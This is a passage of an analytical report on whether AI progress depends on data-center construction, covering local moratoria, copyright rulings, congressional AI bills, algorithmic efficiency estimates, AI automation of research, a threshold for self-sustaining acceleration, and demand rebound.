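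A 2002 Supreme Court ruling supports temporary pauses. It held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Permanent bans could be easier to challenge in court, especially in states that require towns to leave room for every lawful use of land. But most bans on data centers let the owner build something else, so the land keeps much of its value.

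### Copyright

AI developers face legal risk over the books, articles and songs they use to train models. If courts required permission for each work, new models could cost more to train, or developers might have to leave out much of the material.

The largest AI copyright settlement so far left mostly open the question of whether companies may train models on copyrighted work. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, an exception to American copyright law, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. The company had a strong reason to avoid a trial, because the law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or as much as $75 billion in total.

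The payment equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 4% of the cost of a 1-gigawatt data center. A developer can avoid the same liability by buying the books it uses. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, Meta, in a similar case, but mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence that Meta's models harmed sales of their work. He thought better-prepared authors would often win.

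European courts reached different conclusions in November 2025. A Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the rights to German song lyrics that its models had memorized. A London judge rejected most of the photo agency Getty's case against Stability AI, holding that the company's image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. Copyright could still become a serious cost if higher courts rule that training itself infringes it, but the 2025 cases mostly affected how developers acquire their data and what their models reproduce.

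### Bills in Congress

Several 2026 proposals in Congress would restrict AI models rather than the buildings that zoning and air permits restrict. The AI policy publication Transformer described three major ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
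| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some harms, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would directly allow the government to slow AI progress. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in mid-2027, they would not apply until around the end of 2028. Blocking a model could reduce investment sooner, because developers need revenue from new models to pay for the next data centers.

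None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in January, and its unfinished bills lapse with it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help the proposals, but enacting them would require President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

### Stopped, moved or repriced

Law and local opposition have stopped individual projects but not, visibly, the overall build-out. The biggest sites have mostly kept going. Texas approved the gas engines for OpenAI's Shackelford campus 16 days after the elections, and Epoch AI still expected OpenAI's New Mexico site to be finished in 2028 despite its blocked pipeline.

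Opposition has had more effect on where developers build and how they get power. Some look for friendlier towns, and many generate electricity on site. Opposition has also raised costs through deposits, minimum payments and legal bills, but these are small next to the price of the chips. James Pethokoukis, the pro-growth writer of Faster, Please!, expects the backlash to delay construction and make it more expensive, but not to end it as long as investors expect good returns.

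That describes the build-out so far fairly well, but the votes of November 2026 are too recent to have affected it much. Large sites usually take two years or more to build, so many of the data centers due in 2027 and 2028 already have their main approvals. Moratoria usually apply to new applications. If several states pause construction in 2027, the shortfall in capacity will appear in about 2029 or 2030.

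The outcome depends heavily on whether the restrictions stay local. A developer can get around a ban in one Ohio village by moving a few miles. Simultaneous statewide pauses in Texas, Ohio and Georgia would be much harder to avoid, because few other places have enough spare power for the displaced projects.

Pethokoukis compares the backlash with the one against nuclear power. He thinks nuclear power declined as much because of its costs as because of public fear. Its history also shows that construction figures can be misleading, since American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1979 but kept completing dozens of them throughout the 1980s.

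## Whether AI progress depends on ever more infrastructure

If lenders, grid operators or voters slow data center construction, AI progress won't necessarily slow by the same amount, because developers also improve their algorithms. In 2026, those improvements seem to have mattered more than the size of training runs. People on both sides often assume that progress and construction will slow together. Optimists extend a trend of ever larger data centers to predict ever better models, and some critics expect the models to stall when construction does.

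### Training runs under 10^26 operations

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published rare internal data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in AI's abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, whose post is quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

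Aschenbrenner's trend of tenfold growth in training compute every two years implies a much larger figure. OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so the trend would put the leading training run at about 2 × 10^27 in 2026. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a twentieth of that amount. Other developers may have trained larger models, but Anthropic's were among the best available.

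A shortage of chips doesn't explain the difference. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If all 1.475 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could train one model at 40% of peak speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in two days and 2 × 10^27 in under six weeks. Developers evidently judged that most of their chips were more useful for other work.

One of those uses is experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If that ratio still holds, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train needs about 10^27 operations of research compute in total. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so his figures don't mean that Anthropic could do without large data centers.

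California and New York use 10^26 operations as the threshold for their main safety rules. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10^25, so it has a policy interest in these numbers, which strengthen its argument. But the lower threshold would also apply to Anthropic.

### Better models from the same pretraining

Kaplan's data also show one way that models improved without larger training runs. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The table gives 机器之心's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic calculates from many tests.

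| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't test every model under the same settings, though that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

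Reinforcement learning requires chips because the model has to attempt each task many times. Still, it let developers keep improving their models without waiting for a site big enough to pretrain a much larger one.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is measured by the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that this requirement falls to roughly a sixth each year, a sixfold gain in efficiency.

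A test that was hard in 2023 may be too easy by 2025 to show which AI systems are better. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the results of many tests at once. They gave each system an ability and each test a difficulty, and assumed that scores depend on the gap between the two. Systems that took overlapping sets of tests can then be placed on a single scale, even if the oldest and newest never took the same test. With that scale, they could estimate how much less compute a given ability required as time passed.

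The sixfold figure is uncertain, mainly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. McCandlish says people often overestimate the compute used to train Anthropic's models. If the same is true of other recent models, efficiency has been rising faster than estimated.

Other methods produce different estimates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold for all stages of training. They also calculate that the time needed to match the pretraining of GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

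In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute about 44-fold in six years, or just under twofold a year.

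These models were tiny, trained with a ten-millionth of the operations in a 10^26-operation run. Patel and Han think the design improvements matter more for large models, because the improvements mainly made large training runs possible. Without them, training tends to become unstable or run out of memory as models grow. These improvements are algorithmic, but they help only if someone builds the larger cluster.

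If the infrastructure build-out stalled, AI developers would miss out on algorithmic gains that appear only at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10% of the compute in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Davidson expects the loss from a stall to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. Most of the gains they record would therefore be available at the scale they already have.

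### What a slower build-out would cost

If physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales have, and efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If physical growth slows to 1.3-fold while efficiency still grows sixfold, effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year. In orders of magnitude, growth falls from 1.18 a year to 0.89, so progress is about a quarter slower. A thousandfold gain would take 3.4 years instead of 2.6.

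The same fall in physical growth would slow progress more if efficiency grew more slowly, because physical growth would then make up more of the total. With threefold efficiency gains, it would slow progress by about a third.

It is greater still if researchers need more compute to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

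Software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Researchers supply the ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Improvements tend to get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing to maintain the same rate of progress. The table is based on three assumptions: efficiency gains, in orders of magnitude, rise and fall with the growth of research effort; research compute grows at the same rate as physical compute; and research labor grows threefold a year, close to recent growth in the leading developers' staff, unless a row gives a different rate.

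| Assumption | Physical growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 2.6 |
| Build-out slows, research unaffected | 1.3 | 6 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Build-out slows, research needs labor and compute | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Build-out slows, only compute matters for research | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
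| Build-out slows, but research labor grows tenfold a year | 1.3 | 11.5 | 15 | 2.6 |

If research needs both labor and compute, slower construction reduces progress by 43% instead of 24%. If only compute matters, the reduction is 71%. But in the last row, rapid growth in research labor fully offsets the slowdown. No company could hire people that fast, so the extra labor would have to come from AI.

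### Whether research labor can replace compute

In Greenblatt's formula, a developer can make up for missing compute with enough extra labor, but labor may be harder to substitute for compute than the formula implies. If every promising idea needs a large test run and the chips are busy, a thousand more researchers would only add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

Economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute staff and compute for each other by looking at how the companies' mix of the two changed with relative prices. If substitution is easy, companies should use much more of whichever gets cheaper. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. A technique that works on a small model may fail on a large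 one, and testing it at full size is far more expensive.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, is more pessimistic. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, much as in the fourth row of the table, so a slowdown in compute adds years to the wait for AI that can handle month-long tasks. The model assumes that AI labor can't substitute for compute, so we can't use it to estimate how likely such substitution is.

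Cunningham and colleagues suggest some ways to find out. A company could give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results, though this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How much AI research AI already does

Developers have begun to publish figures on AI's share of their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

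OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that figures like OpenAI's should lower expectations. Forecasters often extrapolate from test results to predict how long a task AI can complete. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, this method overestimates the length of task AI can handle by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 at Google. Real research is messier than the tests, which use tidy tasks with clear answers.

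Code output is an even less reliable guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. By the third quarter, daily output per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to Infobae. Research can't have sped up that much. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, making it instant would at most double the researcher's output. Human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

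METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Tadepalli, METR found that research there had accelerated over the past year and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

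Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. If it does, some of the acceleration comes from the extra chips. By Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labor alone would make software progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labor and compute would make it four times as fast. After accounting for the added compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

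The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the same technique later, in which case AI assistance may have had little to do with the speedup. All three explanations could be partly right, but a new training method gives only a one-time boost, while AI assistance could keep growing.

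*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Even researchers who accept the same productivity figures disagree about their effect on AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that making research labor about five times as fast would double overall AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a boost of around 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed.

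### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Recursive self-improvement, with AI designing its own successors, could speed up progress even with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if it needs no growth in compute or human labor. They treat it as a loop and multiply the strength of its three links:

Return to research × effect of AI's ability on research × effect of efficiency on AI's ability > 1

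Each link is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. If the product of the links is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. If it is below 1, the loop still adds to progress, but progress slows unless other inputs grow.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of efficiency on ability at 6.5, based on the past relationship between training compute and scores on Epoch AI's capability index. The effect of ability on research productivity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each one-point gain on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

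They then estimate the actual productivity gain per point. Claude gained 16 points from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, to Opus 4.8. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that an advanced Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is exaggerated.

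However, the threshold is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. The original calculation assumes that efficiency triples each year. With Ho and colleagues' more recent sixfold estimate and the same research effort, the return to research would be about 1.6 and the threshold would fall to 9%, the same as the estimated figure. The original margin of safety is therefore smaller than it looks. That doesn't mean the acceleration has started, because research effort has probably grown faster too, and self-reported productivity is a poor measure of research output.

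Crossing the threshold would not guarantee endless acceleration either. AI may quickly use up the easy improvements, or speed up some parts of the process while slower parts limit overall progress. In Anthropic's scenario for full self-improvement, described by The Decoder, compute is the only remaining limit on the pace of progress. Infrastructure would then matter a great deal, because the developer with the most chips could improve its models fastest.

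### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can advance while construction falls behind. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. On November 24, OpenAI released AI solutions to two of the biggest open problems in optimization.

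In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. Over the same year, buyers faced waits of years for turbines and transformers. Epoch AI had forecast the progress of five large data centers, and all five fell behind schedule that year.

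AI's abilities improved even though the grid hadn't caught up. But the results aren't evidence that infrastructure was unimportant, because the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 despite the delays. The proofs might have come sooner with more chips.

They are also weak evidence about the wider economy. Mathematics requires no permits, patients or deliveries, and an AI can use a computer to check its proofs. Cunningham and colleagues predicted this kind of uneven progress in September. They distinguish narrow abilities, which help with tasks that are easy to check, from the broad abilities that raise economic output. AI could improve quickly at mathematics and programming but much more slowly at messier work.

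Even the results on practical subjects may change little at first. One of OpenAI's two optimization results concerns linear programming, which companies use to plan deliveries and schedules. The result gives a better guarantee for the hardest cases, but existing software already solves most real problems quickly.

### Patel and Erdil on what comes next

The mathematics results changed some forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had previously put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

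Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to from their dates, because an AI could match every expert on intellectual work years before machines do all the jobs in an economy. But Patel and Erdil seem to disagree about how much we can infer about AI research from the success in mathematics.

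AI research is partly like mathematics, because a developer can often measure whether a change makes a model faster or better at a test, and this supports Patel's view. But many of those measurements take a lot of compute, and it is harder to test whether a research direction is worth pursuing. Data could also run short. Erdil raised that concern in 2025, and Patel and Han found in their own experiments that data had contributed more than model design to efficiency at small scale. The shortage may never happen if AI can generate good training data for itself.

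### Why efficiency may increase demand for data centers

Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce the need for infrastructure. If each task takes a quarter of the compute and people run three times as many tasks, total demand falls by a quarter. If they run ten times as many, it rises to 2.5 times its original level. Economists call this increase in use a rebound and have found it with other resources, including coal in the nineteenth century.

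*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to cut the compute cost of a given workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

So far, customers have responded to falling prices by spending more. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Since prices fell over the same period, use must have grown much faster than revenue. Lower prices don't explain all of this growth, because many customers came for abilities that weren't available to buy a year earlier.

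Agents could increase demand further. A person's reading time limits how much they can use a chatbot, but they can leave dozens of agents working overnight. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers. If a million professionals elsewhere used a tenth as much on 250 working days a year, they would spend $60 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic now earns.

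According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), some models also keep getting better results when given more compute per task than they used in training. A drug company with a valuable problem might then pay for a thousand times the usual computation. Efficiency gains wouldn't satisfy that demand, because each one would make a longer attempt affordable.

Developers' own research also increases demand for computing power. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Those agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers. A developer that puts research first during a shortage risks losing some of the revenue that pays for its next data center.
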